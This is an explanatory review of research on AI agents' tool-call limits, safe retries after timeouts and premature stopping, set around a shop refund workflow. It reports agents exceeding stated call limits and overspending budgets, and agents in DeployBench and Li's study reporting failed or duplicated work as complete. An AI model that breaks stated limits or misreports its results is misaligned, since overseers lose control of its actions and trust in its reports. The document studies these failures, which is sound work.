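In thinking mode, GPT-5.2 has the highest perfect solve rate and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest solve rate. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules but often failed to recover when it did break one. About three quarters of the tasks it solved involved no violation, compared with 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the rest by correcting itself after a violation. A model that corrects itself is useful to the shop if the harness blocks every forbidden call and explains why, but the perfect solve rate is the better guide if the first breach already costs money.

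Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of its violations, o3 corrected 19 percent, and the other models fell in between. Violations were most frequent in the resource and response groups of constraints. Within the resource group, the agents most often broke the limits on the number of tool calls.

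These rates make the agents look less reliable than they are. An agent that kept each of seven independent rules 90 percent of the time would still break at least one in 52 percent of tasks. The questions are also difficult even without call limits, so the low solve rates don't measure the effect of the limits alone. The figures describe models as of early 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of the nine.

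Thinking had mixed effects. It raised the perfect solve rate for seven of the nine models, but lowered it by three points for Kimi K2.5 and slightly for Claude Opus 4.6. Ye, Zhang and colleagues found that these two models sometimes rewrote arguments given in the prompt, then changed correct arguments while fixing wrong ones. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 broke per-tool limits less often but the total limit more often, possibly because it planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but explored more with the others. Thinking helped only some models to correct themselves. In one run, Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback that it had to call certain tools together, but ignored the instruction after reasoning that it had already called one of them.

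### Redundant calls without a limit

Agents make many unnecessary calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 221 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several searches or calculations to answer. The examining model marked a call as removable if the agent could have dropped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without losing any evidence for the answer. It found at least one removable call in 183 runs (83 percent) and marked 68 percent of all calls as removable.

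This definition can only be applied in hindsight, because a search has to run before its results can be judged useless. It also treats rechecking a confirmed result as redundant. In the refund run, the validator returned the same $54 as the calculator, so by this standard the call to `validate_refund` might be removable even though the workflow requires it. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which looks for wasted steps by coding agents, uses a definition better suited to workflows. It defines a duplicate step as a call very similar to an earlier one when nothing substantial has changed, but exempts repeated validations, commands whose output varies over time and intended batch work.

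Other studies report lower shares. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), an agent made 1.56 calls per question, of which 0.44 (28 percent) were redundant. A filter for calls with similar meaning cut the total to 1.40 without making the answers worse. But redundant calls fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, so most of the calls it removed were ones the paper had not counted as redundant. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that over 40 percent of calls in a set of movie recommendations were repeats. That figure covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't show the share of repeats within a run.

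Even a new call may not help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, let GPT-5.5 decide when to search the web for 500 questions about people, things and ideas. It searched for 32 percent of them and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when that improved the answer. Some searches made answers worse. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour without searching and received full marks, but an answer written from search results described Coventry City football club and scored 0.58.

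### Training against redundancy

Ye, Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes to make fewer calls. They first had a language model estimate how many calls each training task needs, which they call its reference budget. It also listed the evidence that the agent should find. The reward for a run is

R = [c + (1 − c) · b · Cov] × [1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u))],

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Cov is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found, and b is small enough that a wrong answer always earns less than a correct one. The cost u is

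u = (calls + repeated calls) / reference budget + (1 − Cov),

so a repeated call costs double and missing evidence costs extra.

If a task has a reference budget of four calls and γ = 1, an agent that finds all the evidence and answers correctly earns a reward of 1.00 with four calls, 1.23 with two, and 0.62 with eight different calls. With five calls, one of them a repeat, it earns 0.77. A "low" or "high" tag in the prompt sets the level of effort. During training, the low tag comes with a larger γ, so each extra call near the reference budget reduces the reward more.

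The table gives the success rate on GAIA and the average number of calls per question.

| Model | Before training | Trained, low tag | Trained, high tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

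Under the low tag, the 9B model made 59 percent fewer calls with almost no change in its success rate. More than half of the reduction came from runs that would previously have reached the hard cap of 20 calls. Nearly all the runs that reached the cap had ended in a wrong answer, and their share of all runs fell from 15.6 to 1.4 percent.

The training also removed calls that the agent needed. The judge classed 21 percent of the calls removed from the 9B model's runs as necessary. The 9B model also lost accuracy on four other benchmarks, where most questions need only two linked facts and there are few calls to cut. On one of them, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent under the low tag. The problem was worse with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which compares each run with the shortest correct run in its group and reduced the 27B model to 0.01 calls per run.

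In a fixed workflow, a reward for saving calls could teach an agent to drop a validator that nearly always agrees with the calculator, unless the reward counts the validation as required evidence. Ye, Yao and colleagues trained and tested only on question answering, so they did not measure whether this happens.

### Why agents exceed a limit

Researchers have proposed that training encourages too many calls, that agents lose count, and that they misjudge how much budget a task still needs. The evidence for each claim is incomplete.

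Ye, Zhang and colleagues suspect that training leads models to exceed call limits. A reward for eventually finishing a task, through trial and error if necessary, does little to discourage a model from exceeding a cap on attempts. They did not test this. In the CARE-PO experiments, a different reward sharply reduced the number of calls, which fits the explanation but doesn't show that the original reward caused the excess. The results also show that stating a limit in the prompt may not be enough. With a stated call budget, the untrained 9B model made 8.50 calls per question instead of 8.26, and its success rate fell from 40.2 to 35.4 percent.

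Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether models lose count. They gave models an imaginary $10,000 to spend on tool calls across a set of questions, and varied the price of a call. When the prompt stated the budget and current cost, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still overspent. When the prompt left the budget implicit, all of them failed to regulate their calls. This supports the idea that models track spending badly, although a budget spread over hundreds of questions is much harder to track than a cap of four calls in one run.

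Showing an agent its remaining budget may keep it from losing count of its calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents initial advice on using their budget and added a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With a cap of ten calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a difficult web-search benchmark rose from 10.3 to 12.8 percent, and its average number of searches rose from 7.87 to 8.48. The note helped the agent use its budget, but the experiment can't show whether it keeps an agent from exceeding its budget, because the harness stopped any run that exhausted one.

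An agent can exceed its budget even when it has an accurate count of what remains. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had 50 credits for financial data. After its first call, the harness reported 38 credits spent and 12 remaining. The agent acknowledged that little was left, then requested another expensive tool and went over the budget. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

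Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, examined whether agents can judge how much budget they still need. They recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run and, at every turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more of the budget it would need, or to say that it could no longer finish the task within the budget. If a successful run still needs 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, because its width is 40 percent of the true value. A range that misses the true value scores zero.

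The models' estimates were too optimistic. When a range missed the true value, it was usually too low, and this held for every model on every type of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Agents that did better at the tasks were not reliably better at judging whether a task was feasible, and the correlation between the two was only about 0.35. The models did revise their estimates during a run, but the revisions did not always bring them closer to the true value.

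Training on examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success or failure on the puzzles from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Its estimated ranges remained poor, and even after further training only 47 percent contained the true value. Even without training, ending a run as soon as the model labelled it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

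Lin and colleagues measured budgets of tokens, turns and warehouse resources, and the recorded agents had no budget constraint. Their results make it plausible that an agent would start a task it can't finish within four calls, but they don't explain why an agent would make a fifth call after being told the limit is four.

Some extra calls may have little to do with budgets. In another of Yin's door experiments, the agent could inspect a key before using it, although the inspection returned only information already in the prompt. The agent inspected the key in 14 of 48 sessions. It never did so when the session began with a short exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds. In a separate test, the agent inspected the key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when it was listed second. All of these sessions ended with the door open.

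### Settings that cap calls

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, lists a setting called `parallel_tool_calls` that can limit the model to one call per turn. The name is slightly misleading because, according to the documentation of Llama Stack, an open-source server that offers the same interface, the setting controls how many calls the model can make in a turn, not whether they run at the same time. Turning it off would prevent the agent from making two payments in one turn, but the agent could still make another payment in the next turn.

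A total cap can also miss some calls. Llama Stack supports OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` parameter, which limits the calls in one response, but it counts only calls to built-in tools and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models. The cap would not cover `issue_refund` if the shop writes it as an ordinary function that its own harness executes.

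LiveKit's *Tool loop design*, a guide to building voice agents, describes a setting called `max_tool_steps` that limits how many consecutive tool calls an agent can make before it replies to the user. The default is three. When the agent reaches the limit, the framework queries the model once more with its tools disabled, so the agent has to answer with the information it has. The refund workflow needs four consecutive calls, so with the default setting the agent would look up the order, calculate the refund and validate it, but would have to reply to the customer without having paid the refund. LiveKit advises raising the limit for agents that need longer chains of calls. It also notes that models can propose several calls in one step, so an operator who wants an exact count should also turn off parallel calls.

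Systems differ in what they show the model about a cap and in what happens when it is reached. CCTU returns an error that gives the tool's name, the number of calls made and the number allowed. Anthropic's cap on turns ends the run. The protein agent in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* may make 600 model calls, then up to two more solely to finish its summary and choose its best result. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a power-grid analysis benchmark, shows the model its remaining budget at every turn and logs duplicate validations and budget violations.

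A limit on tool calls works only if the run reaches the code that counts them. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test of CrewAI, an agent framework, with Llama-3.3-70B. The model sometimes added an extra closing brace to a tool call, and the hosting service returned an error. CrewAI retried internally and gave up before its iteration limit could take effect. None of the ten runs finished. *Token Budgets* proposes counting each request to the model against the budget before sending it, whether or not the output contains a valid tool call.

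## When a call that may be made only once fails

The refund workflow requires exactly one call to `issue_refund`. Suppose the agent makes that call for $54 and gets a timeout. The payment service may never have received the request, it may have paid the customer but failed to deliver the confirmation, or it may still be processing the request and pay a minute later. The agent sees the same error in all three cases. If it calls again, the customer may receive $108, and if it doesn't, she may receive nothing.

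### Attempts and effects

"Issue the refund exactly once" can refer to the requests the agent sends (attempts) or the payments the customer receives (effects). The two counts match as long as every call returns a clear result. After a timeout they can differ, because one attempt may have produced no payment and two attempts may have produced only one payment.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on recovery from faults, divides effects further into the request itself, the change the service records, and the result the task calls for. If the service pays twice and the agent then reverses one payment, the customer ends up with the right amount, but the service has still recorded two payments.

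A harness can count only the attempts that pass through it, and many client libraries re-send failed requests without reporting the retries to the model. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated billing, email, deployment and similar services, and recorded every effect. When Li added a layer that silently retried timeouts and server errors, the share of faulted runs that completed the task without a duplicate fell from 72 to 50 percent.

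### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as refunded is idempotent, but paying $54 is not. The client can make the payment safe to repeat by attaching an idempotency key, which is an identifier such as `refund-4821`, to the request. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the original request never arrived, the service processes the retry as usual.

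This protection works only if the service supports keys and the original request included one, because the service can't match a key added only to the retry to the original request. The retry must use the same key and the same amount, and it must arrive before the service deletes the key.

Software can compute the key from the task, the tool and the arguments, as Sah and colleagues do, so that a retry gets the same key. But if a customer returns two identical lamps and the agent refunds them separately, both refunds may get the same key, and the service would pay only once. Including a different item number for each lamp in the arguments would prevent this.

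Some refund tools don't need a key. The one in Li's benchmark refunds a whole charge and returns an error if that charge has already been refunded. The shop's `issue_refund` pays a stated amount, so a second call could pay it again.

Sah and colleagues measured how much keys help when an operation succeeds but its confirmation is lost. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on twelve workflows. With a policy of re-sending failed calls up to three times, 58 percent of trials produced a duplicate. Adding keys helped only a little because only three of the twelve services recognised them. With those three, the agents recovered in 33 percent of the trials that they could complete without a fault. When all twelve services recognised keys, the agents recovered in 97 percent of such trials and produced no duplicates.

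### When a retry is worth the risk

Without a key, the agent has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the original call has paid the customer or still will. Suppose an unpaid refund costs the shop $20 in complaints and staff time, and a double refund costs $100, including the work of recovering the money. A blind retry has an expected cost of 100p, and giving up has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). Retrying is cheaper when

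(1 − p) × 20 > p × 100,

which means that p must be below 1/6. At p = 0.1, a retry costs $10 on average and giving up costs $18. At p = 0.5, a retry costs $50 and giving up costs $10.

In general, the threshold is the cost of an omission divided by the sum of both costs. If staff review every failed refund the next morning, an omission may cost only $5, and the threshold falls to 1/21. The agent can't work out p from the error message, but the shop could estimate it from its records of earlier timeouts. With a working key, a retry can't cause a duplicate, so the agent should retry whatever p is.

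The calculation assumes that the retry itself succeeds and that the agent can't find out what happened to the original call.

### How a status check changes the choice

If the agent can look up the refunds already paid on an order, and the lookup is always correct, it retries only when the customer hasn't been paid and avoids both mistakes. At p = 0.5, this saves an average of $10 compared with giving up.

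A real check can miss a payment. Let m be the chance that it shows no refund even though the original call has paid or will pay. After an empty result, the probability that the original call takes effect is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5, this is 1/11 at m = 0.1, so a retry is worthwhile. At m = 0.5 it is 1/3, and the agent should still not retry. The break-even point is m = 1/5.

How often a check misses a payment depends on the fault. When only the confirmation was lost, the payment is already in the service's records. The six strongest models in Li's study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, checked before retrying, so they produced a duplicate in 0.5 percent of these cases. When the original request was still in progress, the same models produced duplicates in 56 percent of cases, often because they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again.

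Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. A policy that always completes the refund when the original request is lost must re-send the request within some time T. But the original request may instead take effect after a delay longer than T plus the lag of the status check. Until the agent re-sends, it then receives exactly the same information as if the request had been lost, so it re-sends and the customer is paid twice.

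Waiting before the check works if the shop knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds produced the right number of effects in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced the right number in only 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When keys were available for every operation and a wrapper attached them, 94 percent of runs had the right number of effects, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

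A poor status check can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated about 30 percent of operations with a status check but no key, compared with 13 percent of those with neither. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

### When a lookup limit forbids the check

In the shop, `lookup_order` might be the only tool that shows whether a refund was made, and the agent may call it at most once. The agent uses that call at the start of the run. After the timeout, it can't check whether the refund was made without breaking the limit, even though a second lookup wouldn't change any data.

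Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score has the same problem, because its count checks tally calls by tool name, regardless of what each call did. In the earlier shop example, with the same checks and weights, an agent could respond to the timeout in four ways.

| After the timeout, the agent | Payments if the original call failed | Payments if it succeeded | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives up | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
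| calls again without a key | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| calls again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| looks up the order, and calls again if it shows no refund | 1 | 1, if the lookup shows the payment | 0.71 or 0.85 |

The agent that gives up gets a perfect score even if the customer never receives her money. A safe retry with the original key scores the same as a blind retry. The agent that checks first and correctly pays again gets the lowest score, because it has called both `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` twice.

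A harness that enforced these limits would also block the check and the safe retry. The shop could avoid this by adding a separate tool for refund status, or by exempting lookups made after a timeout. It would still want to limit these checks so the agent doesn't keep repeating them.

### RetryBench

A blind retry can turn out well by luck, so its result doesn't show whether the decision was sound. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores permission to retry separately from the result. It permits a retry only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the original call has ended without an effect and can't have one later.

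This rule is stricter than the cost calculation. At p = 0.1, a blind retry would be cheaper for the shop, but RetryBench would still count it as unsupported. A shop that accepts an occasional double payment could reasonably choose a looser rule.

RetryBench gives the model a timeout and a status check that found nothing. It then works out the outcome of the model's decision in three situations: the original call failed, is still in progress, or succeeded but the status check was out of date. A retry with the original key produces exactly one effect in all three. An unprotected retry produces a duplicate in two. Giving up produces no duplicates but omits the effect if the original call failed. RetryBench weights the three situations equally, which corresponds to p = 2/3. With the shop's costs, an unprotected retry would then cost about $67 on average and giving up about $7.

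The main experiments, run at the end of October 2026, covered 1,728 decisions on four software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, creating a release and posting a review comment. Two sets of 480 decisions each tested wording, and the other 768 tested the order of the options.

In the wording tests, the prompt explained how keys worked, warned that the status check could be out of date and gave the key of the original request. Some prompts also showed a second key that offered no protection. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna responded to different descriptions of that second key, with 40 decisions per description.

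| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Made an unsupported retry | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Judged only by duplicates, the last two descriptions look equally good, but the model completed far fewer tasks with the "unrelated" one. With the "candidate" description, all 11 unsupported retries used the wrong key, though each would still have produced the right result if the original call had failed.

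Liu and colleagues then tried three new phrasings of each description. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the second key a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the prompt used a neutral phrase for it. The word "recovery" may have suggested to Luna that the second key was meant for this situation, but the phrases differed in other ways too. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, tested only on the original descriptions, used the correct key every time.

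In the tests of option order, the models were offered no key and weren't told the limits of the status check. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 358 of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 290 of 384. Both retried less often when "retry" came first in the list of options, by 17 to 27 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Most of the difference came from the build and review tasks. Liu and colleagues don't treat either model's retry rate as better, because the prompt gave the models too little information to judge the risk.

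All the models ran with reasoning turned off and made one decision per test, so the results may not carry over to agents that can reason and act over many turns. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect record in the wording tests also depended on having a key. In Li's longer tasks, where most operations did not accept a key, Sol produced duplicates in 65 percent of cases with a request still in progress.

### Verify before retry

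Developers can put the check in the harness instead of leaving the decision to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) tests a wrapper that does this. When a call returns an ambiguous error, the wrapper withholds the error from the agent, waits, and runs a read-only check of whether the intended change has happened. If it has, the wrapper reports success. If it hasn't, the wrapper sends the call again with the same key. If the result is unclear, the wrapper waits and checks again.

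They tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. At the highest level, each call had a 35 percent chance of timing out after the request was sent and a 25 percent chance that its effect would be temporarily invisible.

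| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, without and with the wrapper | Successful runs, without and with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 20%, 0% | 92%, 100% |
| Activate customer | medium | 44%, 16% | 84%, 100% |
| Activate customer | high | 72%, 20% | 64%, 100% |
| Record invoice | low | 32%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Record invoice | medium | 52%, 16% | 96%, 96% |
| Record invoice | high | 76%, 20% | 96%, 100% |

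The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting, but only four of the six reductions were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The comparison favours the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Many current models would have checked anyway. When Li added a similar wrapper to four newer models, the share of runs with exactly the right effects changed by at most one percentage point for three of them and rose from 59 to 62 percent for the weakest, Microsoft's mai-code-1.1-flash.

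The main drawback is that someone must write a check for each task, and a check that covers too little can report a half-finished operation as complete. Duplicates also remained in 16 to 20 percent of runs at the medium and high fault levels. In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with one that checked but never retried. The version without retries succeeded in about 80 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent for the full wrapper, and produced duplicates in 20 percent, compared with 28 percent. They suggest that each retry adds another chance for a fault.

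A wrapper can also make a model less careful. Li tested a more elaborate wrapper, which told the model that the wrapper would verify the outcome before any identical retry. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help less often and duplicated requests still in progress 71 percent of the time, up from 50 percent.

### Errors that forbid a retry

Sometimes the error message includes instructions for the agent. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tests from recordings of deployed agents. They cut each recording just before the original agent made a mistake and had nine models write the next turn. Three model-based judges, two of which were also among the models tested, scored each turn from 0 to 5, and an average of 4 or more was a pass.

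One group of TraceDance tests covers errors that include a request not to retry the tool, the name of a missing field or a condition for the next call. Repeating a forbidden call unchanged scores 0. The models passed 40.9 percent of these tests on average. Kimi K3 passed 57.8 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 27.8 percent despite having the highest pass rate across all TraceDance tests.

These figures don't show how often models ignore a ban on retrying, because Min and colleagues don't report those cases separately. In the one example they print, a software installation failed, and the recommended fix in the error message was to create a separate Python environment. Four of the nine models passed. Kimi K3 created the environment. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the software was already installed and failed the test, even though its check was harmless. A model can therefore score low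 because it was slow to apply a fix, without having made a forbidden call.

Another group of tests, closer to the shop's problem, checks whether a model takes account of an equivalent request that is still pending. The models passed only 13.3 percent of these tests. The tests come from situations in which an agent had already made this mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents make it in normal use.

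### Writing the rule

A single-call rule has to say whether it limits attempts or effects, what the agent should do after a timeout, and whether a read-only check counts toward any limit. The shop could replace "issue the refund exactly once" with the following:

> Pay each approved refund exactly once. Attach the refund's key to the first request and to every retry. After a timeout, check the refund's status. This check does not count as an order lookup, and you may make it up to three times. If the refund has not been paid, retry once with the same key and amount. If the service does not accept keys, do not retry. Pass the case to a member of staff and tell the customer that the payment is unconfirmed.

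The phrase "exactly once" is worth keeping. When Li removed a similar sentence from the instructions, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a status check could have resolved. The instruction about the first request matters too. When agents retried a request that was still in progress, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68 percent of retries did when the original request had no key. Agents changed the key in two retries, and both caused duplicates. A harness that assigns the key itself would prevent agents from omitting or changing it.

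Without a key, passing the case to staff is safer because the agent can't rule out that a request is still in progress. The rule also covers the message to the customer because agents seldom report this kind of uncertainty. In 90 percent of the runs where Li found a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

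## Stopping before the workflow is finished

An agent can also fail the customer by doing too little. If it calculates the $54 refund and then stops, it hasn't exceeded a limit or issued a duplicate payment, but the customer doesn't get her money. A stop is premature if the agent ends the run before taking all the required steps that it was able and permitted to take. If it was unable or not permitted to take the remaining steps, the stop isn't premature, even though the same steps are missing from the trace.

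| How the refund run ends | Premature stop? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calculates the refund, writes that it will validate the amount next, and makes no call | yes | nothing prevented the validation |
| It calculates the refund and asks whether it should continue, though the workflow requires no approval | yes | it already had permission |
| It validates a large refund and asks a manager to approve it, as the workflow requires | no | it may not pay yet |
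| The harness ends the run at its turn cap | no | it can no longer act |
| It finds that the order belongs to someone else and declines to pay | no | the workflow doesn't require a payment |

These cases need different responses. A higher cap would help the run that hit its turn limit, but not an agent that stops with turns to spare. The run waiting for a manager should resume after approval, so the shop would have to score its payment as pending rather than missing. In the last case, the agent is right to abstain. *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether agents know when not to act. An agent trained only to finish every task might pay a refund it should refuse.

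*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that skipped a step it had itself identified. The agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 percent lower. Then it reviewed its own work, found that the neural network was "almost certainly broken", and called the headline result uninterpretable. It could have retrained the network or added a one-line comparison with a naive forecast, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent claim.

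Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5 percent of 800 research runs, the agent found a serious flaw and didn't fix it. They use "premature termination" more narrowly, for giving up at the first sign of trouble while carrying out the work. That category and two related ones make up only about 3 percent of the failures they recorded, so counting only the runs where the agent gave up would miss most of the unfinished work. The runs also had fixed time and token budgets, which Fei and colleagues warn may have contributed to some early stops.

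### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of stopping early at each step, whatever happened before. The chance that it stops before completing n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of stopping early at each step, p, is 2 percent, an agent would end about 33 percent of 20-step runs early (1 − 0.98²⁰). The same agent would stop early in 8 percent of four-call refunds and 60 percent of 45-step procedures. Keeping early stops below 5 percent over 20 steps would require a risk per step of about 0.26 percent.

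Real agents' risk of stopping early varies by task. On some tasks nearly every run stops early, and on others hardly any do, so an average rate can hide a few workflows that almost never finish.

### DeployBench

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can get the software behind published research running on a new computer. In each of its 51 tasks, the agent gets a paper, its code, a cloud machine with none of the necessary software installed, and a time limit of 10 to 60 minutes. A hidden program then runs a small version of an experiment from the paper, such as a short training run, and checks the output. Wang and colleagues wrote setup scripts that pass all 51 tasks, which confirms that the tasks are possible.

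Five models made one run per task, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. In 102 of these failures, the agent ended the run itself before reaching the time or step limit. Every agent also had to write a file describing the setup, and most stated there whether the setup had succeeded fully or only partly.

| Model | Failed runs | Ended by the agent | Of these, reported as a success | Reported as partial |
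|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 45 | 28 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47 | 42 | 17 | 20 |

The two weakest models account for 70 of the 102 stops. GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average and its successful runs 10.2 minutes, so it often stopped with time left. The three stronger models stopped less often, but whenever they stopped on a failed task, they reported success.

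In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent tested its work by running a script or program from the project before finishing, but the test was easier than the hidden one or checked something else. In the other 16, the agent only ran a superficial check, such as importing a library or displaying a help page.

One task used AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training few parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's own library, wrote a test with a toy model, saw it pass and reported success. The paper's experiment adapts a real language model and needs other software that the agent hadn't installed, so the hidden program failed with a missing-module error. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch "self-validation drift".

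The instructions may have contributed to the problem. The prompt asked for a simple test, and the agents never saw the hidden program. A fixed workflow can prevent this by specifying the check that ends the run. The refund agent doesn't have to decide what counts as enough testing, because its workflow specifies `validate_refund`.

Another task shows how hard it can be to decide whether an agent could have continued. SILT, a data storage system from 2011, depends on library functions that no longer exist. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the easier incompatibilities, then stopped and reported a partial setup. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file to replace the missing functions, changed eight other files and passed. The task was possible, but perhaps not for GPT-5.4-Mini. If a stop is premature only when the model that stopped was able to continue, this one may not have been, and the 102 stops are an upper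 limit on the number of premature stops.

### BABA-Bench

The evidence on newer models comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which simulates 47 real cases of patient advocacy, the work of helping patients get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent has to replace a broken walker by finding out which plan covers it, getting a prescription and arranging delivery. The agent contacts simulated insurers, clinics and suppliers, and calls a tool named `finish` when it considers the case closed. It can take up to 150 actions and always sees how many are left.

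Fourteen models worked on each case three times, for 1,974 runs. The agent missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 of them. In 744 of these 1,053 runs (71 percent), it called `finish` with required work still open, and in 219 it reached the action limit. Some of the other 90 may have ended because the harness also capped each run at 300 model outputs.

In the table, the last column is a minimum, because some runs completed the case and also used all 150 actions.

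| Model | Incomplete runs, of 141 | Runs that used all 150 actions | Incomplete runs that ended before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 8 | at least 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48 | 23 | at least 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 27 | at least 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 8 | at least 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 19 | at least 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64 | 10 | at least 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 2 | at least 63 |
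| Muse Spark 1.2 | 67 | 47 | at least 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79 | 2 | at least 77 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniMax M3 | 102 | 1 | at least 101 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 28 | at least 94 |
| Inkling | 130 | 76 | at least 54 |

Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra completed almost the same number of cases, but Muse Spark reached the action limit in a third of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra almost never did. More actions might have helped Muse Spark. Gemini 3.7 Flash used only 46 of its 150 actions on average, and a higher limit would probably have made no difference.

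The agents rarely gave up at the start. They had changed nothing in the simulation in only 3 percent of the early finishes. Among the incomplete runs that ended before the limit, 40 percent lacked only information, such as confirmation that a delivery had arrived. Another 18 percent lacked only actions or forms, and the rest lacked both.

GPT-5.6 Terra's results also show that the risk of stopping varies by case. The model completed 54 percent of its runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed about 7 of the 47 cases all three times and failed about 5 all three times. It actually completed 18 cases all three times and failed 13 all three times.

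### What triggers a stop

In BABA-Bench, agents seem to stop early mainly because they have not identified what remains to be done. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route for each case, listing the operations that complete the case, the evidence each operation needs and any required waits. With the route, the share of runs that reached all the outcomes rose from 38 to 97 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52 to 98 percent for Muse Spark 1.2.

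The routes have a median of 16 operations. If every failure were an early stop, Gemini's completion rates would imply roughly a 6 percent chance of stopping at each operation without a route and a 0.2 percent chance with one. This estimate is rough because the cases differ in length, but it suggests that writing out every step of a workflow prevents most early stops. A long manual may not help as much, since agents in the MANTRA benchmark often missed required calls when they had to find the rules themselves.

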